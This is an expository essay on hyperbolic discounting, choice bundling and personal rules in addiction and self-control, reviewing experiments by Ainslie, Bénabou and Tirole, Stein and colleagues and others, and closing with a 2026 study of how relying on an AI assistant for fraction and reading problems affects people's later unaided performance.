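On average, people's answers were very close to the hyperbolic prediction. Present bias alone fits less well. It also predicts a longer wait with three payments than with one, but for anyone who would wait at all to double a single payment, it predicts that going from three payments to nine will lengthen the wait by about a quarter at most. The observed wait grew by more than 60%.

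The formula was much worse at predicting individuals. The gap between a person's predicted and actual delay had a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of about eight. Some of this was measurement error, since the procedure could register only 32 delays between an hour and 25 years. Stein and Madden found no significant difference between the average and the formula's prediction, but because of the variation they could not establish that the two were close enough to count as equivalent.

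The more serious weakness is that the money was hypothetical. Participants received $1.50 whatever they chose, for a survey that typically took six minutes. Some offers of nine payments were also strange, because at the longest interval the procedure allowed, the last payment would have arrived after 225 years. Most participants stayed far below that, and the effect appeared with only three payments. Even so, Stein and Madden recommend using no more than three in future.

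The way the options are presented may also affect choices. In the three-payment version, two of the three dates are the same for both options. A participant who waits gives up $166.67 today and gets an extra $166.67 on each of the next two dates and $333.33 on the last. That may look like one small sacrifice for a better income. Someone faced with eighteen dated payments might also ignore the dates and compare $500 with $1,000. Either habit would make participants willing to wait longer, even if they weren't adding up discounted values. The close fit to the hyperbola counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, particularly since participants lost nothing by answering carelessly. Thirty participants preferred $500 now to $1,000 now in at least one check question. Stein and Madden left them out of the main analysis, and including them did not change the conclusions.

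### Smokers who choose between losses

Quitting smoking means accepting a smaller discomfort soon to avoid a larger one later, so a smoker's problem is mostly about losses. In *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022) therefore tested bundling with losses as well as gains, in 302 Americans who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day.

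In another of their examples, k is 0.003 per day. Someone who must lose either $450 now or $900 in a year puts off the loss, because $900 in a year feels like $430 today. If the same totals fall due in three yearly instalments, the sooner losses together feel like $269 today and the later ones like $307, so the person prefers the smaller, sooner losses. Bundling should therefore make people more willing to pay early to avoid a larger cost later.

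For each smoker, Stein and colleagues first estimated the delay at which $900 lost half its value. They used that delay as the interval between payments, so that patient and impatient people would start from the same point. This time the computer varied the smaller amount instead of the delay. As before, a choice brought one, three or nine outcomes with the same total.

Smokers gave more weight to the delayed outcomes when there were three or nine of them than when there was one. The increase was larger for losses than for gains. Going from three to nine made no significant difference, unlike in the earlier survey. Stein and colleagues suspect that their method was less sensitive to differences between the larger bundles. The method was also inaccurate in another way. If its first step had worked perfectly, smokers would have been indifferent between a single $900 later and $450 now, but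 the average sooner amount they valued equally to the $900 was above $540 in every group.

The money was again hypothetical, and about 19% of the smokers faced at least one payment date beyond their likely lifespan, though leaving them out changed the results little. A more important limit for smoking is that participants could smoke before the survey. People who have gone twelve hours without a cigarette discount more steeply than usual, and a smoker trying to quit has to choose in that state.

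Stein and colleagues suggest that treatments might work better if they stressed the accumulating harm of continued smoking rather than the accumulating benefits of quitting. This is plausible, since chronic diseases such as emphysema bring a long series of bad days. The experimenters could make one choice determine several outcomes, but a doctor cannot make today's cigarette determine whether the patient smokes for the rest of the year. A treatment would have to persuade smokers to think of their choices as tied together.

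### A sentence about what today's choice predicts

Two experiments tried persuasion. Kirby and Guastello, in *Making Choices in Anticipation of Similar Future Choices Can Increase Self-control* (2001), and Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues, in *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling* (2011), each divided people into three groups. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, describes the conditions:

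- Free: people expected to make the same kind of choice on several dates and could decide each time.
- Suggested: people had the same freedom, but the experimenters told them at the start that their first choice was a good guide to what they would choose later.
- Forced: the first choice settled all the others.

According to the review, people in both experiments discounted less steeply in the suggested condition than in the free one, and least steeply in the forced condition. Stein and Madden note, however, that in Kirby and Guastello's results the suggestion had a significant effect on choices about food but not on choices about money.

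Hofmeyr and colleagues recruited 30 smokers and 30 non-smokers among students at the University of Cape Town. The students made four decisions, two weeks apart, and received the amounts they had chosen. Smokers chose the larger, later sum more often when the experimenters suggested or imposed a link between the decisions, and this preference grew with experience. Non-smokers showed neither pattern. The researchers had expected them to benefit less, reasoning that people who aren't prone to addiction already tend to think of such decisions as a series.

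That interpretation is attractive, but the experiment was small and, with three conditions, can have had only about ten smokers in each. The non-smokers may also have had little room to improve if they were already choosing the later sum most of the time. An important strength of the design is that participants really did come back and choose again, so a smoker in the suggested group who waited the first time could have taken the quick money two weeks later.

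Some of the same researchers later severely criticized this work. In their 2018 study of whether people bundle choices, Ainslie and colleagues argue that neither experiment clearly demonstrated bundling in people. Hofmeyr and colleagues had based each offer on the participant's earlier answers, which gives people a reason to turn down a good offer in the hope of a better one. Kirby and Guastello had asked people to name sums under a procedure that gives them little incentive to be precise. They had also said they would contact participants again for the later choices, but never did.

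Neither team accounted for how extra money matters less to people the more they have. Someone who chooses $100 today over $130 next month may be less impatient than they seem, because $130 is worth less than 1.3 times as much to them as $100. Researchers who ignore this overestimate how steeply people discount.

The wording of the suggestion is also a problem. Kirby and Guastello told people that their present choice was "the best indication of how you will choose every time". Schuhr wrote his doctoral thesis, *Regulation of Choice Behavior*, on the experiment that Ainslie and colleagues later published. In it he objects that this sentence states as fact something that nobody has established and that is probably untrue, though he does not accuse Kirby and Guastello of deliberate deception. Participants who heard the sentence could also easily guess what the experimenters hoped to see, and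 may have chosen accordingly.

This criticism doesn't refute the idea, since it is hard to see how anyone could test a suggestion without making one, and a therapist would have to say something similar to a smoker. But we can't tell how many participants changed how they thought about the series and how many were just being cooperative.

### Two or three choices on one screen

Ainslie and colleagues tested whether people would link choices without being prompted to. They ran seven versions of an experiment with 230 students at Georgia State University, and an eighth in a separate session to check the effect of tripling the sums. Each student chose 70 times between a sum of $10 to $300 and a larger sum four weeks later, at interest rates between 5% and 500% a year.

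Three groups made single choices, in which the earlier payment was due today, tomorrow or in 35 days. Two groups saw two choices side by side in each row of the screen. The first choice was between payment today and on day 28, and the second was between payment on day 35 and on day 63, with the same amounts in both. One of these groups could answer the two choices differently, and the other had to give the same answer to both. The last two groups saw a third choice as well, between payment on day 70 and on day 98. Again, one group could answer the choices differently and the other had to give the same answer to all three.

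A roll of dice determined which row counted for each student, and the researchers paid real money through PayPal on the dates the student had chosen. The average payment was just over $71. To limit the cost, the researchers gave students whose selected payment was $100 or more only a one-in-ten chance of receiving it.

Students who made single choices waited more often when both payments were further away, as a hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic discounter would. But the estimate of β was 0.97, close to Augenblick and colleagues' estimate for money. Bundling therefore had little present bias to correct.

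Students who could answer freely gave almost the same answers to the choice that began today and the one that began in 35 days. Those with three choices per row also answered all three alike. Ainslie and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which some choices follow an exponential curve and the rest a hyperbolic one. They estimated that 29.5% of choices were exponential when students chose singly and 73.7% when they chose in series. The exponential share was about 24 percentage points lower with two choices in a row than with three. Replacing the hyperbolic curve with a quasi-hyperbolic one gave similar results.

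Ainslie and colleagues call this the first valid evidence of bundling in people. They don't count the groups that had to answer uniformly. Someone who must give the same answer for today and for day 35 can't show that they are more impatient about today, so their choices will look exponential whatever their preferences are. The evidence has to come from students who were free to take the money today and wait next time, but chose not to combine the two.

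The result is suggestive but imprecise, as the 95% confidence interval for the increase of 44 percentage points runs from about 7 to 82 points. The choices also appeared next to each other with identical amounts, so a student hurrying through 70 rows might have worked out one answer and repeated it. This would produce the same consistency as bundling.

Consistency is also different from patience. A student who takes the earlier payment all three times looks just as exponential as one who always waits. The discount rates that Ainslie and colleagues estimated within each type of choice did not change significantly when choices came in series. Their model implies more waiting overall because the exponential choices had the lower rates. For choices about $300, the estimated exponential rate is about 9% a year, and the hyperbolic rate is roughly 120% a year over a four-week wait. But the increase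 in waiting is inferred indirectly from a complicated model, and the 9% estimate is uncertain.

The most important limitation is that the students made all their choices in one sitting. They decided on day 0 what they would receive on day 35 or 63, so none had to wonder whether they would stick to a plan. A smoker who turns down a cigarette today still has to turn down tomorrow's, and has to believe that today's refusal makes tomorrow's more likely. The students' choices did not depend on such a belief. Hofmeyr and colleagues' participants were closer to the smoker's situation, but the group that chose freely, without any suggestion, waited less.

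### A second film next week

Just knowing that a choice belongs to a series can make people less patient. Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, offered 80 students a free film rental for the coming weekend. The students could pick from four lowbrow films, which other students had rated as tempting but of little lasting benefit, and four highbrow films with the opposite ratings. Half thought they were making a single choice, and the other half were told they would choose another film the following week. Among those who expected a second choice, 80% took a lowbrow film, compared with 57.5% of those who expected only one.

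Khan and Dhar think this happens because people feel guilty about choosing the tempting option, and the prospect of another choice reduces the guilt. People believe they can enjoy the comedy now because they will watch the serious film next week. This belief is too optimistic. In a separate experiment, people made fewer virtuous choices than they had predicted.

In a second experiment, Khan and Dhar found that a simpler explanation, a taste for variety, did not account for the results. Someone who wants to see one film of each kind might start with the more enjoyable one. In another experiment, they changed what people believed about their next choice, and this changed how many gave in to the present temptation. That is the best support for their account, because it directly tests whether this belief affects the present choice.

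The stakes were low, and few people regret an evening spent watching a silly comedy, so the film experiment is weak evidence about serious self-control problems. The students also never made the second choice, because the researchers gave everyone a $5 voucher and ended the experiment. But the result is what we would expect from the arithmetic at the start of this section. The person choosing between $500 and $1,000 most wanted to take the $500 now and wait for the $1,000 on every later occasion. If they think of the later choices as still open, seeing the whole series reminds them of this option.

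Khan and Dhar point out that adding up the drawbacks of a series of choices changes a person's mind only if the person thinks their present choice predicts the later ones. This may reconcile their findings with those of Kirby and Guastello and of Hofmeyr and colleagues. In all three cases, people knew that more choices were coming. The smokers who became more patient had also been told that their first choice predicted the later ones well. The students who chose lowbrow films had not been told this, and could assume that they would choose differently next week.

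This makes it risky to base practical advice directly on the laboratory results. All the experiments on people took place in a laboratory or an online survey, mostly with sums of money. When Stein and colleagues published their survey of smokers in 2022, they knew of no clinical study that had tested telling patients that their current choices predict their future ones. Trials of commitment contracts, such as the bank's in Mindanao, didn't test this either, because smokers who sign those contracts aren't asked to see one day's choice as settling the next.

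Stein and Madden propose prompting smokers at each urge, perhaps through a phone, to compare years of good health with years of smoking. Researchers could test this by giving one group this prompt and another group an equally frequent reminder that mentions only today's cigarette, then comparing how many people quit. The prompt would need careful wording, because a smoker who hears that this cigarette is one of thousands may conclude that it hardly matters and that there will be plenty of chances to refuse one later.

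## The abstainer's rule and the first exception

A former drinker who has resolved never to drink again has to decide again every evening, because no experimenter makes one evening's choice apply to the rest of the year. Each evening, the most appealing plan is to drink now and abstain starting tomorrow.

Yet some people keep such rules for decades. A personal rule is a policy that a person sets for themselves, with no outside enforcement. They treat each new choice as a test of that policy. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) gives examples such as smoking only after meals or writing five pages a day. It cites a survey in which 37% of respondents had set themselves a detailed spending budget, and 45% of those said their spending would rise a great deal without it. They could break the budget on any day, so its effect on their spending needs explaining.

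### A game against one's later selves

Suppose that, like the daily cigarette described earlier, each evening's drink brings an immediate pleasure of 6 and a later harm of 10, and that the drinker has a β of 0.5. Tonight, the drinker values a drink now at 1 and a drink tomorrow at −2. The table shows how the drinker values each combination tonight.

| | Abstain tomorrow | Drink tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
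| Drink tonight | 1 | −1 |
| Abstain tonight | 0 | −2 |

Whatever happens tomorrow, drinking tonight is better by 1. But drinking on both evenings is worse than abstaining on both. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but if both inform, both serve longer than if both had kept quiet. People who play such a game repeatedly can cooperate, because each fears that cheating now will make the other cheat next time.

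In *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie and Monterosso describe how a person's successive selves could reach a similar truce. The drinker knows from experience that their plans don't survive temptation, so what they do when tempted now is better evidence of their future behavior than an intention to stop tomorrow. If they drink tonight, they must expect to drink on other evenings like this one, and if they refuse, they can expect to refuse again. Tonight's choice therefore changes what they can expect from the whole series of later evenings, and a lapse puts their abstinence on all of them at risk.

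The stake can be large. Say the drinker will either stay sober for the next thirty evenings or drink on all of them. Staying sober is worth 2 an evening, or 60 altogether, while tonight's drink is worth 1. If drinking tonight lowers their chance of staying sober by more than one in sixty, they should refuse, even with their full bias towards the present. But the rule won't stop someone who has almost no faith in it. If they give themselves only one chance in a hundred of staying sober, drinking tonight risks at most 0.6, so they drink.

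Bratman, who defended keeping to a plan in the self-torturer's case, objects that this is not a true prisoner's dilemma, because nobody wants to punish their own past self. Ainslie replies in *Willpower with and without effort* (2021) that punishment isn't necessary. After a lapse, the drinker expects less cooperation from later selves and so has less reason to cooperate now, which has the same effect as retaliation.

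### Evidence that turns into a cause

Treating tonight's choice as evidence can look like a confusion, because refusing a drink won't strengthen a weak will, even if accepting it might reveal one. Bénabou and Tirole mention an experiment by Quattrone and Tversky in which people held a hand in very cold water. People kept the hand in longer if they believed that tolerating the cold was a sign of a healthy heart, and took it out sooner if they believed it was a sign of a bad one. Tolerating the cold couldn't improve their hearts, and a drinker who abstains to get a good sign about themselves may be making the same mistake.

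Ainslie answers that the prediction affects the thing predicted, which he calls recursive self-prediction. A person's beliefs about their heart don't change it, but whether they drink tomorrow depends partly on what they believe tomorrow. If they remember drinking tonight, they will expect less from another attempt at sobriety and have less reason to make one. Tonight's drink therefore makes tomorrow's more likely by changing the drinker's evidence, and they are right to take this causal effect into account. Ainslie points to similar loops in panic and nausea, which grow when a person notices their first signs.

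A thought experiment by Monterosso isolates this incentive. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that they will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever they do now. Refusing the cigarette in front of them then seems pointless. If the angel says instead that they will never smoke again after today, refusing seems unnecessary. The smoker has a reason to refuse only if their future smoking isn't already settled, and Ainslie concludes that the cigarette matters as a precedent. The argument also applies to the drinker in the table, who gains 1 from tonight's drink once the later evenings are fixed. But it doesn't show that one evening's choice influences the next.

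Researchers have found this hard to test. Ainslie describes an experiment in which 200 adults did long, boring tasks on two occasions a week apart. Beforehand, they said how much they intended to do, how much they thought they would actually do, and how far they expected to revise their figures after the first session. They showed little awareness that the first session would teach them anything about the second. Ainslie objects that nobody had told them to control themselves, so they probably didn't regard their intentions as resolutions. His objection is fair, but it also means the experiment can't support his theory.

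Bénabou and Tirole draw more encouragement from the money choices in Kirby and Guastello's experiment. The experimenters first found, for each student, a pair of sums that produced a preference reversal. When students learned that they would face the same choice five times and could answer differently each time, 33% switched to waiting. When the experimenters also suggested that the first choice predicted the others, 46% switched, but the groups were too small to show that the suggestion made a difference. Some of the 33% might have switched if simply asked again, because selecting students who have just shown a reversal also selects some who answered carelessly.

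The theory also doesn't explain what stops a person who drinks tonight from deciding in the morning that the lapse didn't count. They would have good reason to decide this, because a fresh start would restore their hopes for the whole series. But if they foresee the fresh start tonight, they have no reason to fear a lapse. Bénabou and Tirole raise this problem for models in which people know exactly how biased they are. For a lapse to matter, the drinker has to learn something from it that they can't choose to ignore.

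### Forgetting the craving and remembering the drink

In Bénabou and Tirole's own model, people don't know how strong their will is. They find out during a craving, but later they can't recall how the craving felt, so they have to judge themselves by what they did. It is plausible that people forget this way. Bénabou and Tirole cite research in which patients' reports during painful medical procedures differed systematically from their ratings of the experience afterwards. People also have a motive to remember themselves as strong.

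The model covers two days. Each morning, the drinker either starts drinking or tries to abstain. If they try, they face a craving in the afternoon and either give in or hold out. These payoffs are invented but meet the model's conditions:

- Drinking from the morning gives an immediate pleasure of 18.
- Trying and then giving in brings benefits worth 20 later.
- Trying and holding out brings benefits worth 35 later, but the craving costs 10 in the afternoon.

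Because of present bias, the pleasure of 18 counts as 18/0.8, or 22.5, in the morning. In the afternoon, the craving counts as 10/β, which is 12.5 for a strong-willed drinker (β = 0.8) and 16 for a weak-willed one (β = 0.625). Holding out adds 15 to the later benefits, so if tomorrow didn't matter, the strong-willed drinker would hold out and the weak-willed one would give in.

They do this on the second and last day. That morning, the drinker doesn't know which type they are. Trying is worth 25 to a strong drinker and 20 to a weak one, and its expected value has to be at least 22.5, so they try only if they think they are at least as likely to be strong as weak. Without the morning's bias, trying would only have to beat 18, so even a weak drinker would do better to try. Mistaken confidence therefore helps a weak drinker by getting them to try.

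This gives a weak drinker a reason to hold out on the first afternoon. If they give in and remember it, they will know the next morning that they are weak, so they won't try and will get 18 instead of 20. Avoiding this loss of 2 adds to the 15 they already gain by holding out, and the total of 17 just outweighs the craving's 16.

Bénabou and Tirole look for an equilibrium, in which each choice is best given the person's beliefs, and the beliefs follow correctly from how each type behaves. A drinker who starts out at least 50% sure of being strong holds out on the first day, whether strong or weak. At 40%, this can't be an equilibrium. If weak drinkers always held out, success wouldn't be evidence of strength, so the drinker would still be at 40% the next morning and wouldn't try. A weak drinker would then have had no reason to hold out on the first day. In equilibrium, a weak drinker instead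 holds out two times in three. A success then raises confidence to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3), or one half, and the drinker tries again the next morning half the time.

In the model's example, a weak drinker gives in on the first day if the chance of remembering the lapse is below one half. Keeping a diary can therefore strengthen a rule, and Bénabou and Tirole show that this can work even if the drinker never writes down a failure. If a true entry is easy to write and a convincing false one is hard to invent, the drinker can record only the successes and later read a blank page as a lapse.

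Outside help can backfire, because a drinker whom somebody else keeps sober on the first day learns nothing about their own will. Someone who started at 40% is still at 40% and doesn't try on the second day, though they might have tried after holding out without help. This could be one reason fewer than half of the smokers who passed the Mindanao bank's test at six months passed again at twelve, although losing the financial incentive would be enough to explain it.

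The model answers the objection about evidence and causes, because a lapse changes what the drinker knows and they can't undo this by announcing a fresh start. Its weakness is that it requires people to know little about their own willpower. Someone who has broken dozens of promises over twenty years of heavy drinking should have a fairly exact idea of theirs, yet many such people eventually stop. The model might explain these cases better if willpower varied from one period to the next, so that there was always something left to learn. Ainslie accepts most of Bénabou and Tirole's conclusions but thinks they need to assume forgetting only because they attribute impatience to sudden arousal.

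### Keeping a resolution without predicting anything

Bratman and the philosopher Richard Holton explain how people keep to their plans without appealing to what tonight's drink predicts about future drinking. According to Ainslie, Bratman first advised people not to reconsider their plans. He later allowed them to reconsider, within limits set by the fear of regret, and he has also argued that people are under some rational pressure to be constant. As Ainslie reads Holton, a resolution works by keeping people from reconsidering it. The drinker learns which thoughts lead back to drinking and turns away from them early, much as Ignatius Loyola told people not to imagine sinful acts.

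On this kind of account, the drinker made up their mind in a calm moment, and wanting a drink is no reason to reconsider. Some philosophers would let them reconsider only if they learned something they had not anticipated and that would have changed the original decision. A craving at a wedding doesn't qualify, because the drinker already knew when they decided that they would be going to weddings.

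The angel's second message, that the drinker will abstain from tomorrow on whatever they do tonight, separates the two approaches. A drinker who cares only about precedent then has no reason to refuse tonight, but one who doesn't reopen resolutions still refuses, because tonight was part of the resolution. An easy first test would be to ask long-term abstainers what they would do after such a message, though people may be poor judges of this.

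Ainslie's main objection is that people sometimes do reconsider, with the drink in front of them, and still refuse. In the psychologist William James's account of the effort of will, the chooser keeps both options in view and knows how much they are giving up. A policy of not reconsidering can't explain those refusals, but it may well describe someone in their tenth year of sobriety who walks past a bar without weighing whether to go in.

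### New Year's Eve, then Saturdays

An abstainer who wants a drink can keep their rule and still drink if they find a reason why tonight doesn't count. In Ainslie's example, they reason that drinking on New Year's Eve would not endanger the rest of the year. One evening a year would do little harm, but the danger is that the same argument could also justify drinking on their birthday, on someone else's, or on Saturdays.

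A good exception is one that the person can't produce at will. According to Ainslie, someone who runs every morning can skip a run because of a storm without weakening the habit, but if they skip one because they don't feel like running, they will soon be running only when they feel like it.

Bénabou and Tirole extend their model to cover excuses by supposing that resisting is harder on some days than on others. A strong-willed person always holds out on an ordinary day, and a weak-willed one always gives in on a hard day. The rules differ in what a strong-willed person does on a hard day and what a weak-willed one does on an ordinary day.

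| Rule | Weak-willed person, ordinary day | Strong-willed person, hard day |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | Gives in | Gives in |
| Flexible | Holds out | Gives in |
| Bright-line | Holds out | Holds out |
| Compulsive | Gives in | Holds out |

The flexible rule is often the best, because people give in only when holding out really is too hard. But they can keep to it only if they can later tell a genuine excuse from an invented one. If people can always persuade themselves afterwards that the day was hard, those with weak wills give in more often on ordinary days, because they can excuse it later. Strong-willed people become more rigid, because they no longer believe their own excuses. Bénabou and Tirole present this as a new, testable prediction.

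"Never" is easier to enforce than "drink moderately" because anyone can tell the difference between no drinks and one. Two drinks and three are no more clearly separated than neighbouring settings on the self-torturer's dial, so a moderate drinker can always move the limit. This fits figures Ainslie cites, in which most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit for good, but only 5% of overweight dieters, who can't resolve never to eat, achieve lasting weight loss. The comparison is only weak evidence for bright lines, though, because the groups also differ in other ways. A dieter has to handle food several times a day and gets hungry whatever the rule is.

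Alcoholics Anonymous asks its members to admit that they are helpless against alcohol, which seems odd advice for people who must refuse it every day. Ainslie interprets it as a ban on bargaining. Members who believe that one drink always ends in loss of control can't tell themselves that a small exception will be safe. They have to think about a drink the way countries think about nuclear weapons, any use of which they treat as a step towards general nuclear war, and not the way they think about tariffs, which they can raise and lower without destroying trade.

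### After the first drink

The belief that one drink would end their sobriety protects the drinker only until the first drink. After that, they no longer have 60 to lose, and another drink is worth 1 again. Psychologists call the sudden loss of confidence after a lapse the abstinence violation effect, and have described it in alcoholics, smokers, dieters and binge eaters. Bénabou and Tirole cite the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues, who argue that "Just Say No" campaigns often backfire severely because even a minor transgression can make self-control collapse.

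A lapse might turn into a relapse for reasons other than loss of faith. The alcohol itself might set off a craving, or a bad month might cause both the lapse and the relapse. Ainslie cites a 1977 paper which found that alcoholics' craving followed the belief that they had drunk alcohol, not the alcohol itself. That is good evidence against a purely chemical trigger. But people who have always heard that one drink leads to irresistible craving may start to crave simply because they expect to, without thinking about the strength of their will.

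Either way, by convincing people that one drink means disaster, a strict rule may prevent many first drinks but make the remaining ones worse. A rule that cuts lapses from five a year to one is bad if the one lapse lasts three months and the five would have lasted a day each. To say whether "never" is the right rule for a given drinker, we would need to know both how often people lapse and how long their lapses last.

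Some people limit the damage by narrowing the rule. Ainslie imagines a student who tries to speak up in class and loses their nerve. If they conclude that they just can't talk in class, rather than that they are cowardly in general, they protect their confidence elsewhere but stop trying in class. Smokers do the same when they say they have to smoke after a meal. Ainslie calls these abandoned areas "lapse districts", after the vice districts that many cities tolerate. People can also keep faith in a rule by avoiding noticing that they have broken it, which protects their expectations for a while but lets the lapses continue.

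### Rules that cost more than they save

Holding out can also be a mistake. Suppose the person in the two-day example is a dieter, and on one day in ten, such as a family wedding, the immediate loss from resisting cake is 16 instead of 10. Holding out adds only 15 to the later benefits, so even a calm, patient judge would tell the dieter to eat the cake that day.

But a strong-willed dieter who reads every lapse as weakness has more to lose. If they eat the cake, they won't try to diet tomorrow, and they will get 18 instead of an average of 24.5. Fear of losing this 6.5 raises the benefit of holding out to 21.5. With a β of 0.8, the strain of holding out, which is 16, feels like 20. That is still less than 21.5, so they refuse the cake. If they trusted their own excuse, they could eat it and go back to the diet the next day.

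In Bénabou and Tirole's model, this dieter is rigid because they fear caring too little about the future, even though to an observer they seem to care too much about it. Bénabou and Tirole apply the idea to misers, workaholics and people with anorexia, and suggest that a person with anorexia would be better off if they could forget about controlling their weight. This may describe how some people with anorexia think about food, but the model leaves out everything else that contributes to this dangerous illness.

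The evidence on thrift concerns milder cases. Bénabou and Tirole report figures from Kivetz and Simonson's studies, in which people chose in advance what they would receive if they won a draw. About 25% preferred a luxury, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, to cash of equal or greater value. Only 8% turned down the cash when the other prize was practical, such as credit towards groceries. Those who picked the luxury said they were afraid they would spend the money on things like rent. This suggests that a sizeable minority expect their rules about money to be stricter than they would like.

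Taxi drivers may also give up income for a rule that is easy to enforce. Camerer and colleagues found that many New York drivers worked each day until they had earned a target amount, then stopped. They therefore worked longest when customers were scarce, and could have earned more in the same total hours by working longer on busy days and stopping earlier on slow ones. But drivers who let themselves stop whenever business is slow have an excuse to go home on many afternoons, and a daily target removes that excuse. Other researchers dispute whether drivers behave this way.

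### Resolve, distraction or habit

Psychologists use the word "willpower" for several different things, and Ainslie tries to separate them. He calls it resolve when a person resists a temptation because they see the choice as a test case for many others. He calls it suppression when they keep their attention off the temptation or dampen their appetite for it, like the children in Walter Mischel's experiments who tried not to look at a marshmallow. Ainslie used to equate willpower with resolve. He now thinks people use both, but that suppression takes effort and can't last long unless resolve supports it.

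His best evidence that resisting can be easy comes from people who are certain they won't give in. Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath, and flight attendants who never smoke on flights, report no urge to smoke at those times, though they have strong urges at others. If willpower meant pushing cravings away, a day without cigarettes should take a lot of it. The flight attendants are obeying an external ban, so their case is evidence about certainty but not about personal rules. The Orthodox smokers are a better example of a personal rule, since many of them could smoke in private.

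Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, a commentary published with Ainslie's article, reply that resolve always takes effort, and that the effortless cases are habits left behind by earlier resolve. This is partly a disagreement about words, because Ainslie also thinks successful resolve turns into habit. But he distinguishes two kinds of habit by what happens after an interruption. A person can put their clothes on in a different order for a week and easily return to the old order. If they skip their morning run for a week without an excuse, they may never start again. The running habit must therefore have depended on something that each unexcused absence put at risk, even if the runner had stopped thinking about it.

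Another commentary on Ainslie's article, by the anthropologists Pamela Acquaro and Richard Sosis, describes an Alcoholics Anonymous technique called "playing the tape through". A member who craves a drink imagines the first sip and everything that would follow, perhaps as far as arrest or hospital, then imagines what would follow from staying sober and compares the two. This makes the member consider the whole series when the first drink is most attractive, which is the opposite of distraction. Acquaro and Sosis explain why the technique should work but don't report a trial comparing it with distraction.

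Brain imaging hasn't settled the matter either. Ainslie cites an experiment in which men could wait up to ten seconds for a more appealing erotic picture or see a less appealing one immediately. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is active when people suppress an impulse, was less active if the men had committed themselves to waiting. If resolve replaces suppression, it should reduce activity there too. But the men used an outside commitment device, so nobody yet knows whether a private rule has the same effect.

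Resisting temptation often fails. *Willpower is overrated*, another of the commentaries, reports that some studies of everyday life find that resistance works reasonably well, while others find that it succeeds in fewer than half of attempts. These rates don't distinguish between methods, so we can't tell from them whether a clear personal rule works better than looking away.

In *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie (2021) observed that none of the commentators seemed to deny that people discount hyperbolically. They disagreed more about how much this explains. *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?* (2021) argues that Ainslie gives discounting too much weight, and that people also have to learn to deal with uncertainty. A former drinker who doesn't know whether one drink would set off a binge might adopt the rule "never" as a precaution,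 even without present bias. But a drinker with only this reason would judge a drink on New Year's Eve the same way in November as at the party. If the exception starts to look reasonable only once someone is holding out a glass, the problem is a preference reversal.

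## Twelve fraction problems with an AI assistant

A student who has an AI system solve an exercise saves effort immediately but loses some practice that might have been useful later. Someone who does this for a whole course may end up less able than they wanted to be, much as a smoker ends up with a habit they wanted to avoid. The comparison holds only if the help harms the person later and the person rejects the result. Researchers have fairly good evidence of the harm but much less evidence that people reject the result.

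### The assistant disappears after problem twelve

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people in the United States online for three randomised experiments. In the first, 354 people got fifteen fraction problems. During the first twelve, just over half had an AI assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, beside the problem. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem and earned $2.60 however well they did.

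People solved more problems and skipped fewer while they had the assistant. Once it was gone, they did worse than people who had worked alone from the start. The table shows how each group did on the final three problems in all three experiments.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
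| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a serious flaw. To check that everyone could do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the assistant could pass this check by copying answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. It probably removed many of the weakest people from the control group but very few from the AI group. In the extreme case where none of the excluded people could have solved a single test problem, the averages without exclusions would have been 54% for the control group and 55% for the AI group, so the flaw could account for the whole difference between the groups.

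Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone began with three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded those who solved none of them. They gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to those three problems, so both groups lost something before the test. The checks now removed 41 people from each group. The gap in solving shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, which is about one fewer problem solved for every five or six people. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. This is much better evidence of harm than the first experiment, but the harm is much smaller.

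The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. People answered five questions with or without the assistant, then three alone. The AI group solved fewer of the last three and skipped more, and both differences were significant. The pretest had only one question, so we know less about how able the two groups were at the start. When the researchers left out the two weakest people in the AI group to make the groups equal in size, the gap in solving was still 11 points.

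It is less clear why the AI group did worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that after getting answers within seconds, people find their own work slow and tiring by comparison, and that people who haven't struggled with a problem don't find out what they can do. Lack of practice might explain much of the difference in fractions, because in both fraction experiments one of the three test problems was identical to a practice problem that the control group had had to work out for themselves. Practice explains the reading results less well, because answering five questions is unlikely to improve anyone's reading much. Some people may also have skipped questions because they were annoyed at losing the assistant. The researchers tested everyone straight away, so they don't know whether the effect lasted until the next morning.

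### Answers, hints and people who ignored the assistant

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Solved alone | Skipped | Change in solving since the pretest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 (61%) | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 82 (27%) | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
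| Not at all | 37 (12%) | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

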